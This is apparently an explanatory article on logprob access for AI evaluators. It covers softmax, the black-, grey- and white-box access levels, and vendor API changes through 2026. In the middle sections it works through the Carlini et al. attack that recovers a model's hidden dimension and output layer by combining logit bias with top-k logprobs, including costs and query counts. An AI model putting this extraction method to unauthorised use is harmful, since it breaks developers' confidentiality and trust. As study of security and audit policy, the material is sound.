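# Restricting logit and log-probability access for external evaluators of AI models

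## What are logits and log-probabilities, and why are they disputed?

Logits and log-probabilities are scores that a large language model computes for every piece of text it could produce next. Software uses these scores to pick one piece, and a person chatting with the model sees only that text. For some years, several developers let programmers see some of the scores through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), and researchers came to rely on them for measurement. Developers have since restricted or removed this access on many newer models, and one documented reason is that the scores reveal parts of the model. External evaluators, meaning people or organizations outside the developer who test a model by contract, by law or independently, want the same scores for their own work.

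### From text to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, each with its own number. The list of a model's tokens is its vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives a vocabulary size of 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. The word "time" with a space before it and the same word without one are separate tokens, and OpenAI warns its customers that a capital letter can change how a word is split into tokens.

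The model turns the tokens of a prompt into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through many layers of computation. The result is one vector, usually written h, which contains all the information the model uses to choose the next token. The length of h is called the model's hidden dimension, or width. In the LLaMA family it ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, which is much smaller than the vocabulary.

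The last step uses the output layer, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by h, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a single number, the logit of that row's token. A high logit means the token fits well at this point in the text.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens (pot, pan, bowl and spoon) and a hidden dimension of 2. Given the prompt "To make soup, you'll need a", it computes h = (1, 1). The rows of W are (1, 1) for pot, (1, 0) for pan, (1, −1) for bowl and (0, −1) for spoon. Each token's logit is the dot product of its row with h, which gives 2 for pot, 1 for pan, 0 for bowl and −1 for spoon.

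Logits are not yet probabilities, since they can be negative and do not sum to 1. A function called softmax converts them. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

probability of token i = exp(logit i) / (sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary)

For the toy model, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which total 11.475. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.644 for pot, 0.237 for pan, 0.087 for bowl and 0.032 for spoon. The last stage of an ordinary language model can therefore be written as softmax(Wh). The full distribution is the set of probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at one position.

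Software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, so "pot" comes up about 64 times in 100. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Users can often adjust sampling by setting the temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the toy probabilities to 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002, while a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, gives a range from 0 to 2 and a default of 1, though not every model accepts the setting.

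### What an interface shows, and what it hides

Most interfaces that reveal scores return log-probabilities, or logprobs. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. Pot has a logprob of −0.44, pan −1.44, bowl −2.44 and spoon −3.44. The highest possible logprob is 0, which means certainty. Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that adding up the logprobs of the tokens in a passage gives the logprob of the whole passage. If a model gave two tokens in a row a probability of 0.644 each, the pair would have a logprob of −0.88 and a probability of about 0.415.

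The four logprobs fall in steps of exactly 1, as the logits do, because softmax preserves the differences between logits and discards their overall level. Adding 5 to every toy logit makes them 7, 6, 5 and 4, and multiplies each exponential, and therefore their total, by about 148. The factor cancels, so the probabilities stay at 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. An observer who has only the probabilities cannot tell which set of logits the model computed.

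The observer loses nothing else, however. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) recovers the logits, up to a constant shift, by subtracting the average logprob from each logprob. For the toy model this yields 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which are the original logits lowered by 0.5. A developer who withheld logits but published logprobs for the entire vocabulary would therefore reveal almost all the information in the logits.

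Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that developers withhold the full set mainly because of cost, and perhaps also to prevent abuse. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer would come with 50 million scores. The usual compromise is top-k output, which gives scores for only the k most likely tokens at each position. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on extracting training data through APIs, lets k range from zero (text alone) to the size of the vocabulary, and gives 20 as the usual maximum.

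With top-2 output, a user of the toy model sees pot at 0.644 and pan at 0.237. The user can calculate that the remaining probability is 0.119, but not how it is divided between bowl and spoon. In a similar example from OpenAI, GPT-4o mini was classifying a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. It gave "Art" 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%, which leaves 1.38% spread over tokens that the output did not list.

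The hidden remainder can spoil a measurement. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered yes or no and the researchers subtracted the logprob of "no" from the logprob of "yes". (For pot and pan, the same subtraction gives 1, the difference between their logits.) With one wording of the question, they had to discard five GPT-4o mini results because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list of top tokens. They had settled for a yes-or-no test because some closed APIs give logprobs only for text the model generates, not for text the user supplies. Under this separate restriction, an evaluator cannot directly measure how probable a particular paragraph is under the model, however large k is.

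Some APIs also let the user change the scores. Logit bias is a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's logit before the model picks the next token. OpenAI accepts values from −100, which effectively bans the token, to 100, which effectively forces it. A bias of +3 on bowl raises its logit from 0 to 3 and makes it the most likely token, with a probability of about 0.657.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Top-2 output | Probability with +3 on bowl |
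|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pot | 2 | 0.644 | −0.44 | 0.644 | 0.242 |
| pan | 1 | 0.237 | −1.44 | 0.237 | 0.089 |
| bowl | 0 | 0.087 | −2.44 | hidden | 0.657 |
| spoon | −1 | 0.032 | −3.44 | hidden | 0.012 |

If the API reports scores after adding the bias, the top-2 output now lists bowl and pot. Bowl was previously part of the hidden 0.119, and the user, who chose the bias, can subtract it from bowl's score. Logit bias can thus reveal much of what a top-k cap hides, which is why it is used so heavily in parameter extraction, which recovers some of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from its answers to queries.

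### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Auditors describe their access to a system with three terms borrowed from software testing, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can write inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings. White-box access opens the whole system, including the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer), and allows further training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares a black-box auditor to someone who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every component.

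Logprobs are grey-box under this scheme. Casper and colleagues include sampling probabilities among their examples of grey-box access, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies both logprobs and logits as grey-box. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) ranks access by level. The lowest level is the model's output alone, the next is logits or logprobs, and the higher levels are the hidden layers, one at a time, starting with the last.

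"Grey-box" covers a wide range of access, including both a list of five logprobs and a view of the model's internal activations. Researchers also define the categories differently. Charnock and colleagues count training a model further on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues treat it as close to white-box. Security research uses "black-box" more broadly, and Carlini and colleagues apply it to models whose APIs return logprobs. A black-box attack in their sense may therefore use information that a black-box audit, as Casper and colleagues define it, would lack. It is safer to ask which numbers someone received than to rely on these labels.

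Logprob access is a form of grey-box access, close to black-box. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, sampling probabilities allow one extra family of tests, in which attacks use the probabilities to guide the search for a harmful prompt. Studying the model's internal mechanisms requires deeper access.

### The public API and the evaluator's access

In arguments about logprobs, people often conflate access through the public API, which is the same for every customer, with the access a developer gives to a particular evaluator, whether chosen by the developer or appointed under the law.

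A developer has to assume that some customers on the public channel are competitors. Logprobs have become scarce there for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the developer guide to the GPT-6 models, tells programmers to remove logprob requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so their customers get no logprobs. The guide does not rule them out for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned logprobs to customers.

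An evaluator's access can be quite different from a customer's. Charnock and colleagues contrast testing the commercial product with testing through a special API before release. Special access might include a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or a switch that turns off the safety filters. It can also come with conditions that would be unworkable for millions of customers, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire and logs of everything the evaluator does. No technical barrier prevents a developer from giving logprobs to evaluators while withholding them from the public.

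Evaluators under contract may or may not have access to a feature that is missing from the public documentation. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Independent researchers have the fewest options because they have no agreement with the developer. They get the same access as customers, so every restriction on the public API applies to them.

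### The dispute

Evaluators' best argument for access is accuracy. Charnock and colleagues note that logits and logprobs allow a direct estimate of how a model's behaviour is distributed, while an evaluator with only text has to sample repeatedly. In the toy model, an evaluator with only text would need roughly 1,240 draws to estimate the 0.032 probability of spoon with a standard error of half a percentage point, whereas one with the full distribution could read it directly. Developers respond that the same numbers reveal proprietary information, and they can cite an attack by Carlini and colleagues, who spent less than $20 on the ordinary API to recover the entire output layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that leaves the layer's exact entries undetermined. The risk remains even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator. Charnock and colleagues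 accept that grey-box access could expose details such as the hidden dimension, though they think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain the risk. Finlayson and colleagues defend the leak itself because it lets outsiders check whether a provider has quietly changed its model. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues still described the dispute as an unresolved tug-of-war, with auditors asking for more access and companies citing trade secrets and privacy.

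## How can token probabilities reveal a model's weights?

Token probabilities can reveal some of a model's weights because the last step in computing them is a matrix multiplication. An outsider who sees enough products of one fixed matrix can reconstruct most of it. Carlini and colleagues used this to attack OpenAI's commercial models around the start of 2024, and the details of their attack explain many of the restrictions developers have introduced since.

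Researchers were using output probabilities to recover model weights before large language models existed. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied online services that hosted small predictive models and returned a confidence value with each answer. For a logistic regression with d input features, the confidence value is 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))), where x is the input, w holds d weights and β is one more parameter. The logarithm of the odds is w·x + β, so each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model they had trained on Amazon's service. Without confidence values, their attacks on some kinds of model needed up to 100 times as many queries.

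Later researchers extracted small neural networks by starting at the input layer and working forwards. Their methods needed continuous inputs and high-precision outputs, and could not handle components such as attention, which lets a language model combine information from different tokens. Carlini and colleagues started with the output layer instead.

### Why logit vectors fill so little space

The model computes all the entries of a logit vector from the h numbers in its last internal vector, where h now stands for the hidden dimension. In the toy model from the previous section, h is 2. Suppose that three prompts lead it to the internal vectors (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 1). Multiplying each by the output layer gives these logits for pot, pan, bowl and spoon:

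- prompt 1: (2, 1, 0, −1)
- prompt 2: (2, 2, 2, 0)
- prompt 3: (4, 3, 2, −1)

The third vector is the sum of the first two. Any other prompt would also produce a weighted sum of the first two, because every internal vector with two entries is a weighted sum of (1, 1) and (2, 0). The logit vectors therefore all lie on one plane, even though each has four entries.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. Carlini and colleagues base their attack on a lemma about rank. Let W be the output layer, with l rows (one per token) and h columns, and let Q be the matrix whose n columns are the logit vectors for n prompts. The rank of Q is at most h. It is exactly h if W has rank h and the internal vectors for the n prompts span h dimensions.

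To prove the first part, let H be the matrix whose columns are the n internal vectors, so that Q = WH. Each column of Q is W times a column of H, so it is a weighted sum of the h columns of W. The columns of Q therefore lie in a space spanned by h vectors, and the rank of Q cannot exceed h.

For the second part, suppose W has rank h. Its h columns are then linearly independent, so W maps only the zero vector to zero, and multiplying independent vectors by W keeps them independent. Since H has rank h, it has h independent columns, and multiplying them by W gives h independent columns of Q. The rank of Q is therefore at least h. By the first part, it is also at most h, so it equals h.

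The two assumptions are mild. One would fail if all the attacker's prompts produced internal vectors in a smaller subspace, and the other would fail if the output layer left some of its width unused. Carlini and colleagues found that both assumptions held for all the larger models they tested.

Researchers had known about the rank limit for years as the "softmax bottleneck", which *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) credits to Yang and colleagues. They had studied it as a limit on which probability distributions a model can express. The limit barely changes when logits are converted to logprobs. The conversion shifts all the logits in a vector by the same amount, so it can add only one new direction, the vector whose entries are all 1. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) therefore bounds the rank at h for logits and h + 1 for logprobs. Subtracting the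 average logprob, as before, removes the extra direction.

### From singular values to the output layer

An attacker can measure the rank with singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a matrix Q as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose non-negative diagonal entries, the singular values, are in descending order. Each singular value measures how much the data vary along one direction, and the number of non-zero singular values equals the rank. The three toy logit vectors have singular values of about 6.76, 1.54 and 0, so the rank, and therefore the hidden dimension, is 2.

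Because models compute with rounded numbers, singular values that should be zero come out as small positive values. Carlini and colleagues therefore find the hidden dimension, h, by locating the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. They tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, each new prompt added another substantial singular value, so they could not yet determine h. Beyond that point, the number of substantial values stopped growing. An attacker who wants only h can use the scores of slightly more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

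The same decomposition also yields the output layer. The attacker keeps only the h substantial singular values and multiplies both sides of Q = UΣVᵀ by V. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, so this gives QV = UΣ. Since Q = WH, it follows that W(HV) = UΣ. HV is an h-by-h matrix, which Carlini and colleagues call G. The attacker has computed U and Σ and so knows WG, the output layer multiplied by an unknown matrix.

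Further queries can never determine G completely. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of every internal vector would leave every logit the same. More generally, the inverse change to W can cancel any invertible change to the internal vectors. For LLaMA 7B, with 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the output layer has about 131 million entries and G has about 17 million. The attack therefore determines most of the layer's information, but none of its individual weights.

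An attacker can, in principle, narrow the ambiguity somewhat. Most language models rescale their internal vectors to a standard length, and only rotations and reflections preserve length, so fewer changes to the vectors would go undetected. This cuts the number of undetermined quantities from h² to about h²/2. Carlini and colleagues wrote an algorithm that uses this constraint and demonstrated it on Pythia-14M, a very small model. But its running time grows as fast as h⁶, which is about 7 × 10¹⁹ steps for a hidden dimension of 2,048.

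They tested the basic attack on six open models, whose true weights they could inspect. The error in the last column is the root-mean-square difference between the true and recovered entries of the output layer, after aligning them with the best-fitting h-by-h matrix. Randomly initialized weights would give an error of about 0.02.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered | Error in output layer |
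|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

GPT-2 Small is the only model whose full width the attack clearly failed to recover. When Carlini and colleagues examined its internal vectors directly, they found only 757 distinguishable directions at ordinary precision. The remaining 11 appeared at higher precision, with much smaller singular values, so the attack had correctly measured the width that the model effectively uses. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights at 8-bit or 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory, made no meaningful difference to the attack's result.

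The singular values can also reveal whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Both rescale the model's internal vector, but LayerNorm first subtracts the average from it. If the attacker subtracts the average response from all the logit vectors, only a LayerNorm model loses one dimension. Carlini and colleagues saw this loss in two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, as they expected for descendants of GPT-2.

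### Getting full vectors from five logprobs

The method described so far assumes that the attacker can see a logit for every token, which no production API offered. But OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and let users add a logit bias to up to 300 tokens per query, and these two features together were enough to carry out the attack.

The attacker chooses a reference token R, usually the likeliest one, and adds a bias B to some other token i, large enough to bring it into the top five. Write z for the original logits and y for the logprobs that the API returns. Softmax lowers every logit by the same quantity L, the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials after the bias:

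y_R = z_R − L

y_i = z_i + B − L

The attacker does not know L, which changes with every bias. But both tokens appear in the same response, so subtracting one equation from the other eliminates it:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

(The equation printed in the paper has a minus sign before B, which is a slip.)

The toy model can be used to check the formula. Its top-2 output already shows that pot's logit is 1 higher than pan's. With the earlier bias of +3 on bowl, the API lists bowl at a logprob of −0.42 and pot at −1.42. With pot as the reference, the formula gives −1.42 + 0.42 + 3 = 2, which is the true difference between pot's logit of 2 and bowl's logit of 0. (Subtracting the bias would give −4 and wrongly make bowl likelier than pot.) The same bias on spoon raises its logit to 2, level with pot, and the API lists both at −0.92. The formula gives 0 + 3 = 3, which is also correct. These three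 queries to a top-2 API give the attacker the full distribution. If pot's logit is set to 0, the recovered vector is (0, −1, −2, −3), which is the original (2, 1, 0, −1) lowered by 2.

With top-5 output, the attacker can bias four tokens at once and compare each with the reference token, so each query reveals four logits. In general, an interface that shows k logprobs reveals k − 1 logits per query.

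For a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, finding that dimension takes slightly more than 2,048 prompts, with the logits of slightly more than 2,048 tokens for each. At four logits per query, that is roughly 2,048 × 2,048 / 4, or just over a million queries. Recovering the output layer requires the logits of every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that takes roughly 2,048 × 50,000 / 4, or about 26 million queries.

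Because OpenAI charged by the token, Carlini and colleagues also looked for ways to get more from each query. They gave one token, x, a large bias and four others a slightly smaller one, so the model wrote x repeatedly while the other four stayed in the top five at every position. Each repetition lengthens the text by one token and so counts as a new prompt, with x as the reference throughout. This saves many tokens when the API adds overhead to each query. For the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, the overhead was seven tokens, so the basic method used 2.25 tokens per logit. Ten repetitions would reduce this to 0.45.

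The recovered logits agreed with the true ones to 23 bits, or roughly seven decimal digits. Another method needs no reference token and in theory reveals five logits per query, but in practice it was numerically unstable, needed extra queries and reached only 11.5 bits of agreement. Carlini and colleagues also devised attacks for APIs that return no logprobs, at a higher cost.

### What it cost, and what it recovered

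With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of the company's models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
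| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct. For babbage, finding the hidden dimension took fewer than 4 million queries and recovering the full layer took fewer than 40 million, in line with the rough estimate above. After the usual alignment, the recovered layers of ada and babbage matched the real ones with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, respectively.

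For the other three models, the cost of extracting the full layer is a projection. According to the notes to the paper's results, the team did not run the layer attack on these three, to keep the weights secure, although one sentence in the paper reports that it worked on all five. The evidence that someone could have taken gpt-3.5-turbo's output layer is therefore indirect. It consists of the correct widths the team recovered and the results of the layer attack on the two older models and on open models, the largest of which was four times as wide as babbage. This is still good evidence, because the mathematics is the same for every model of this form and the cost can be calculated from the width and the vocabulary size.

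At OpenAI's request, the team did not publish the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson and colleagues, who had independently found the same weakness, soon published an estimate of about 4,096.

### What stayed secret

The attack recovered only the output layer. The output layer makes up about 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B (131 million entries) and about 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. The other layers hold nearly everything the model has learned about turning a prompt into a useful internal vector, so a competitor with only the output layer could not run the model.

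The method does not extend directly to the next layer down. The rank lemma works because the output layer is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. The layers below contain non-linear steps, such as functions that suppress some values and pass others, and their outputs do not stay within a fixed flat space. Carlini and colleagues say the attack probably cannot extend to a whole model, at least not directly, because a single non-linear step breaks it.

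Researchers have since made progress on the inner layers, but only with much better access than an API gives. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, from Qwen and Gemma models. With high-precision outputs, the typical error was below 1%. Their attacker feeds chosen numbers directly into a block and reads its output, whereas an API customer can send only tokens and see only the scores produced after all the later layers. Shi and Fu state that getting from those final outputs to the block's own responses "remains unsolved". The attack by Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, requires the same access, which they suggest could arise where a service lets someone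 run one module of a model separately.

Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, went further and recovered a complete block, including its attention, with about a million parameters. The block was synthetic and not part of a larger model, and the attacker again chose its numerical inputs and saw its output vector. Zheng and colleagues also describe a November 2026 method that handles several layers together. It works on small synthetic models and requires the model's final internal vectors at every position, computed at very high precision.

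Someone who knows WG can take any full logit vector and solve for the internal vector behind it, up to the unknown matrix G. Stealing the output layer would therefore give an attacker an approximate view of the last internal vector, which is one of the things a multilayer attack needs. It would not let the attacker choose continuous inputs or obtain the missing precision, and no published work has combined output-layer stealing with a multilayer attack on a deployed model. Still, it partly supports the remark by Carlini and colleagues that the stolen layer makes a model slightly less of a black box and might help future attacks.

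### How much harm does the theft do?

Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer", and left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does, in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs. The width has some commercial value because it often correlates with the total number of parameters, which OpenAI declined to disclose for GPT-4. But a rival who wants the model's abilities gains far more from its answers than from its output layer.

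Full logits might also make it easier to copy a model without recovering its weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* arranged language models' logits in a matrix, with a row for each prompt and columns for the logits after many possible continuations, and found that a matrix of much lower rank approximates it well. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn to imitate any model with this property by querying its full next-token logits. They tried a simplified version of the algorithm on a tiny story-writing model, and the copy produced readable but clumsy sentences. The proof assumes that the approximation improves much faster with rank than it does in the real model they measured, so the result is mainly theoretical for now.

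The stronger reason for concern in 2024 was that the attack worked at all. Carlini and colleagues write that most people, themselves included, had thought it impractical to extract weights from production models. They had thought of the method in 2020 but set it aside, and they did not realize until October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. After the usual 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

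## What have developers removed from their interfaces, and why?

OpenAI's models still offered logprobs after the repairs of early 2024, and the larger withdrawals came later. By late 2026, the public APIs returned no logprobs for GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3 models, any of Anthropic's Claude models or xAI's newest Grok models. The companies have explained little of this, so most accounts of their motives rely on the timing and on what the companies kept.

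### OpenAI

Developers first removed the ability to score text that the user supplies. OpenAI's original completions API had an "echo" option, which repeated the prompt in the response. Users who also turned on logprobs received the log-probability of every token in the prompt, so they could measure how probable any paragraph was under the model. From 2023, users could no longer combine the two settings. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), whose oldest entries date from October 2023, has no entry for the change and therefore gives no reason for it.

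OpenAI extended logprobs to the Chat Completions API, the interface for its chat models, on 15 December 2023, the same month that Carlini and colleagues warned the services they had found vulnerable. The changelog has no entry for the repair of 3 March 2024. Its two entries for that month concern a different product, the Assistants API.

OpenAI's repair probably changed how logprobs and logit bias interact, since the attack relied on using them together and OpenAI removed neither. *Beyond Indistinguishability* lists GPT-4 with up to 20 logprobs per position, four times as many as Carlini and colleagues had. (The same list gives five for Microsoft's Azure service, which also sells OpenAI's models.) In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports successfully requesting 20 logprobs from GPT-4.1 nano, a model from April 2025.

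Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, brought a much broader restriction. OpenAI hides this working from customers. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reported that none of the company's reasoning models had returned logprobs since the first, o1-preview, appeared in September 2024, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, didn't either. The person who started the thread had used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, and had to stop requesting them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Forum posts like these are good evidence that users lost access to logprobs, but they don't reliably explain why.

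Logprobs partly returned with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users found that they could get them with the model's new default reasoning setting, "none". OpenAI's release note mentions faster responses but not the return of logprobs. Some requests still produced none. *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for nine tokens when sent a greeting, but returned none when the same request used Structured Outputs, a feature that forces the answer into a format the programmer defines. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs with that feature on. The user who reported the problem wanted logprobs as a measure of confidence in classification labels, and classification often calls for a fixed format.

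Early in 2026 some users thought that OpenAI had withdrawn logprobs again. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one reported that requests to GPT-5.2 had begun to fail a few days earlier. Another tested four models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position, but requests for two or more failed on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. All four still returned the logprob of the chosen token. A later post reports that requests for 20 alternatives had started to work on GPT-5.4 but that GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

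This looks like a fault, because the failed requests returned a generic server error with a suggestion to try again, whereas OpenAI has specific messages for deliberate refusals. The same thread includes two of them, one for customers who lack permission and one that reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

The record is clearer for the GPT-6 series because OpenAI documented it. According to the launch entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), dated 3 September, GPT-6 Astra does not support logprobs, custom temperatures or custom values of top_p (a setting that limits sampling to the likelier tokens). The entry gives no reason. GPT-6 Sol followed on 22 September with the "none" setting that logprobs require. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at the same standard input and output prices but without that setting, so customers who upgraded lost access to logprobs.

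In October OpenAI also introduced the Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into "typed answers" and accepts up to 400 questions per request. The API could replace logprobs in some classification work, though the changelog has no mention of probabilities in its output.

### Google

Google's policy has changed more often. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls, and another user found that several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models rejected all such requests. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that Google's interface for software written for OpenAI's API rejected the logprobs setting as an unknown field, and someone replied that the feature was "not yet supported".

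Google then promoted the feature in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), which announced logprobs on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform for businesses, with 1 to 20 alternatives at each position. Dong, a developer relations engineer at Google, suggested using logprobs to send doubtful classifications to a human reviewer, offer likely next words as someone types, and check how well retrieved documents support an answer.

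About three months later, on 24 October 2025, users of the Gemini API (Google's simpler service for developers) began getting an error when they requested logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody in the discussion *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* had found an announcement of the change. One user got logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Pro by switching to Vertex AI. Another complained that access had come and gone for almost a year, sometimes on one service and sometimes on both.

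In 2026 Vertex also stopped returning logprobs for newer Gemini models. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describe logprobs requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that worked one day and failed the next. In August J_Kvt asked Google in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug or a decision. Someone who apparently works for Google replied that the behaviour was "WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", but gave no reason and did not say whether Gemini 4 would return them.

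J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one user in the earlier thread had reported losing them on the 2.5 models as well. That loss was therefore either temporary or limited to some customers.

### Anthropic, xAI and open-weight models

Claude has never returned logprobs to customers, so Anthropic had none to withdraw. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude from software written for OpenAI's API, lists logprobs, top_logprobs (the setting for k) and logit bias as "Ignored". A program that sends these settings gets an ordinary answer and no error message, so if an evaluator's script used logit bias to force a yes-or-no answer, Claude would answer freely without any warning.

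xAI did offer logprobs and then stopped. According to xAI's *Chat Completions*, older Grok models return up to eight alternatives per position. For Grok 4.20 and later models the API silently ignores the request. It does not support logit bias at all. Customers can still set the temperature and top_p, so xAI removed the scores separately from the sampling controls, whereas OpenAI dropped all three together on GPT-6 Astra. xAI gives no reason either.

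Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a person who runs the model can compute every logit. The software that serves these models usually has an option to return some of them. For example, Hugging Face's server program, Text Generation Inference, returns logprobs for output tokens on request, as a user explains in *Add scores output from TGI*. It can also score prompt tokens, as OpenAI's echo option once did, but only if the operator enables this when starting the server. It normally offers a top-k list instead of full logits.

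Commercial hosts of open-weight models have similar settings. LangChain, a library that connects programs to many model providers, lets customers of the host Fireworks choose how many top logprobs to receive, and it documents the same setting for Together, another host. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of an open specification based on OpenAI's Responses API, includes an optional field for the number of top logprobs, so a provider that adopts the specification can return them without designing its own format.

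### The position in late 2026

The table gives the public position, based on documentation and forum replies from August to November 2026 and on older sources for the open-weight rows. "Unclear" means those sources are not enough to determine the answer.

| Models | Logprobs | Largest k | Logit bias | Prompt-token scores | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | Unclear | No | Reasoning is always on |
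| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently yes | Unclear (20 on GPT-4.1 nano) | Unclear | No | Reasoning effort must be "none" |
| Gemini 4 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | |
| Gemini 3.X | No | None | Unclear | No | "Working as intended" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20 | Unclear | Unclear | Reliable only through Vertex AI |
| Claude | No | None | Ignored | No | The API returns no error |
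| Grok 4.20 and newer | No | None | Unsupported | No | The API returns no error |
| Older Grok models | Yes | 8 | Unsupported | No | |
| Open-weight models on Fireworks or Together | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The customer sets k |
| Open-weight models on one's own server | Yes | Up to the full vocabulary | Yes | Yes | The operator must set this up |

Several OpenAI entries are unclear because the company documents its settings mainly by API and only partly by model. In its Chat Completions reference, OpenAI warns that support for a setting can differ between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". The second row includes "apparently" because OpenAI implies in its GPT-6 guide, but does not state, that logprobs work with reasoning turned off.

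### What the companies have said

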